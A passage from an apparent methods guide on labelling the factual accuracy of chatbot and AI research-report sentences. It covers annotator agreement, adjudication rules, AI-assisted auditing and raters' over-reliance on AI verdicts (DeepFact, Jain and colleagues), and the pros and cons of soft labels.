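A claim counted as factual only if it passed all four. Kappa rose to 0.58. Practice may explain part of the increase, because the round without guidelines came first, but the change is large enough that the guidelines probably helped.

Annotators still disagreed mostly about claims involving feelings or relations, especially causes. When one customer was "concerned" that a membership card hadn't arrived, some annotators accepted the claim that the customer was frustrated, while others saw only concern. Another customer was happy with a new plan's coverage but was also moving, and the annotators disagreed about which of these had prompted the change of plan.

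Shin and colleagues excluded the claims people couldn't agree on, 31 about sentiment and 53 about relations, and kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.82. Excluding them is reasonable for a test set that needs one correct answer per claim. But a project that scores whole chatbot answers has to label the difficult claims too, so 0.58 is the better guide to the agreement it can expect.

A stricter rule, such as accepting an emotion only if the customer names it, could probably have produced more agreement. Annotators would then reject many reasonable inferences, so the labels would be more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

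Agreement also depends on how much the task leaves to judgement. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared model answers with verified reference answers and supporting evidence. Their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. They didn't have to establish the facts themselves, so their high agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were more careful than the FECT annotators.

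### Choosing a final label

Some disagreements will remain under any guideline, but most project teams still want one label per claim. Adjudication is the procedure for getting from several labels to one.

Majority vote is the simplest rule for combining ratings. It works best when people make independent mistakes, which they often don't. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowd workers judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If five raters each had an independent 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that many raters were wrong about the same sentences, and a vote can't correct an error that most raters share.

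A vote also ignores the reasons for the labels. If one annotator finds a decisive page and two others don't, majority vote leaves the claim unsettled. Niwa and colleagues avoid this with the JSFactCheckBench rule described earlier, in which a verdict with evidence outranks "not enough information". They take a majority vote only when "supported" and "refuted" conflict:

| Three annotators' labels | Majority vote | JSFactCheckBench |
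|---|---|---|
| supported, supported, not enough information | supported | supported |
| supported, not enough information, not enough information | not enough information | supported |
| supported, supported, refuted | supported | supported |
| supported, refuted, not enough information | no majority | discussion |

The JSFactCheckBench rule settled 98% of the factuality labels automatically, and two further annotators discussed the rest. The 98% includes claims on which the annotators disagreed, so it isn't an agreement rate.

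The JSFactCheckBench rule works well when annotators miss evidence but poorly when one of them chooses the wrong label by mistake. In the case of Luis Guillermo Rivera, two annotators correctly chose "inconclusive" and one mistakenly chose "supported". Majority vote gives the right label, but the JSFactCheckBench rule would give "supported". A sensible compromise is to let a label based on evidence override "not enough information" only after another person has read the passage and confirmed that it settles the claim.

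Discussion can deal with any of the four causes, because people can show each other passages and explain how they read the claim. But it takes longer, and agreement afterwards may only mean that somebody gave in. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a second annotator from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first. Such deference raises agreement without making the labels more accurate. Kappa should therefore come from the labels people chose before talking to each other, as in *Move Fast and Mend Things*.

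### Reopening labels when someone brings evidence

All of these rules produce a label that then stays fixed. DeepFact lets a challenger reopen it. The dataset consists of sentences from "deep research" reports, long surveys of a topic that AI agents compile from many sources. Huang and colleagues label whole sentences because they don't trust automatic methods to split them cleanly. Their rule has four outcomes:

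- **Contradictory**: a reliable source refutes at least one claim in the sentence, and no equally strong evidence supports that claim.
- **Inconclusive**: no claim is contradicted, but at least one is inconclusive.
- **Supported**: sources support every claim, and no equally credible source contradicts any of them.
- **None**: the sentence contains no claim that anyone could verify.

The sentence thus takes the lowest label among its claims, as in AVeriTeC's rule for claims joined by "and".

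To measure how accurate expert labels are, the researchers recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant fields and gave them reports on the students' own questions. The researchers hid 143 sentences with known answers in these reports. They had deliberately introduced an error into 120 of them, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that was too general. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly.

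That figure mainly shows that specialists overlook many errors in long technical reports. It doesn't mean that 40% of ordinary expert labels are wrong, because most of the hidden sentences contained planted errors, whereas only 27% of the other test sentences turned out to be unsupported. If the scoring merged "contradictory" with "inconclusive", as it did for the models, someone who rejected every hidden sentence would have scored 84%. The result is still worrying for anyone who treats specialists' labels as final.

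Huang and colleagues then ran three rounds of a process they call Audit-then-Score. An AI agent labels each sentence and gives its reasons. Where it disagrees with the current label, the expert compares both sets of reasons and changes the label if the agent's evidence is stronger. The agents improved from round to round, and the experts' accuracy on the hidden sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 85%, then to 90.9%.

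The published percentages for the first of these rounds correspond to the following counts:

| Expert's own label | Agent's label | Expert right after the audit | Expert wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 64 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 19 | 4 |
| wrong | right | 32 | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 16 |

The agent helped the experts correct 32 labels and misled them on four. The gain does not seem to come from seeing the sentences a second time, because the experts corrected none of the 16 that the agent had also got wrong (bottom row). Those 16 also show the method's main weakness, which is that it misses errors shared by the expert and the challenger.

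The experts spent less time rechecking labels than creating them. The three audit rounds took 34.5% of their total time, partly because the number of test sentences needing their attention fell from 621 to 182. In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of the conflicts in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from auditing them all, while auditing only a quarter gave 76.2%.

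Repeated challenges from AI systems could gradually shift the labels towards those systems' own tendencies. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. The present results also involve a conflict of interest, because their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, supplied the challenges in two rounds and was then scored on the finished dataset. It came first with 83.4%, against 69.1% for the best rival using the same language model. Some of that lead may come from having helped to set the labels. A fairer comparison would use claims that none of the competing systems had challenged, or let all of them challenge the labels before scoring.

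### Showing annotators what an AI found

AI can also help while people are still choosing their labels. Jain and colleagues tested this with a model that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On its own, the model was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, well above the human majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the model's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

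The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the model's work. On the 280 difficult sentences, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement. These raters did better than unassisted ones when the model's verdict, which they had not seen, was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

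Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdicts did even better when the model was right, at 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. They relied on the model too much, despite warnings that it could be mistaken. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In a further experiment, majority votes by raters who saw only the evidence brought the combined accuracy of people and model to 91.3%. But as the pool of raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the model's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

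This seems to conflict with DeepFact, where experts improved greatly after seeing an agent's verdicts and reasons. The relative accuracy of people and AI probably explains much of the difference. DeepFact's first agent was right on 104 of the 143 hidden sentences and the experts on 87, so following the agent usually helped. On Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it advised. The DeepFact experts had also committed to a label before seeing the agent's, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI.

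Annotators can therefore use AI to find passages, but they should record their own label before seeing its verdict. The verdict is more useful afterwards, as a challenge that somebody has to check. Projects should also retest the assistance periodically, since help that suits beginners may hinder experienced annotators. Jain and colleagues counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate, so their results don't show whether assistance helps people tell false claims from unsettled ones.

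### Keeping the disagreement

Some projects publish a soft label instead of a single final label. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each verdict. If six of ten annotators call a claim true and four call it false, its soft label is 0.6 true and 0.4 false. AmbiFC, for example, keeps every annotator's verdict.

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) examined whether people's ratings scattered around one answer, as random errors would, or formed separate groups. The study took about 500 pairs of sentences from five datasets and had 50 people rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. This task is close to checking a claim against a passage.

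For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One assumed a single bell curve and the other allowed several. Most pairs needed only one curve, but 20% had a substantial second group, and models with several curves were generally better at predicting the ratings that had been set aside. In one example, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. A majority label would have hidden this disagreement, which would probably have appeared again with more raters.

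Disagreement rose with more context in a separate test, where Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people two words, two sentences, or a full paragraph with a sentence to judge. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase, but they also give people more material to interpret differently.

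Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that a model should have to predict the whole distribution of human judgements. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) extends the argument to training. When annotators disagree systematically, training a model on soft labels instead of a single winning label teaches it to reflect the disagreement rather than predict one label with certainty.

These arguments apply only partly to truth labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions light because they wanted natural judgements. A truth-labelling project can specify how much inference to allow, and the results from FECT suggest that this removes some disagreement.

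A soft label can also preserve mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a language task in which people disagreed because they had trouble imagining an alternative scenario, although usually only one label was correct. Keeping everyone's answers would have made errors on a difficult task look like differences of opinion.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate labelling errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and marked which made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their reason.

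By this test, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one erroneous label. Agreement, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew their own mistakes. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only the labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted. Part of this rise is automatic, because removing disputed labels tends to increase agreement. The researchers drew the pairs from a collection in which people were already known to disagree, so the error rate is probably higher than in ordinary data.

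Other annotators' approval didn't reliably show whether a label was correct. One annotator decided that a text saying newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each contradicted a price of up to $5. On rereading, the annotator withdrew the label because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the original reason.

After annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. Both sides are therefore partly right, and it makes sense to ask annotators to recheck their reasons before anyone calculates a soft label. In this study the recheck took each annotator 15 hours, on top of 26 for the original labels.

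Soft labels also need many annotators. If two out of three people choose "true", the 95% interval for the share of all such annotators who would choose it runs from about 9% to 99%. Fifty judgements per claim would give a far more precise estimate, but at the $2.50 per judgement that Niwa and colleagues paid, each claim would cost $125. That is affordable for a small sample of disputed claims, but hardly for a whole dataset.

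Readers can also mistake a soft label for the probability that a claim is true. If 60% of annotators call "Water boils at 100 °C" true and 40% call it false, they may have different altitudes in mind, and then a conditional label is more informative than the percentages. Soft labels are therefore most useful for disagreements that remain after annotators have looked for a mistake, a missing condition or a second reading and found none.
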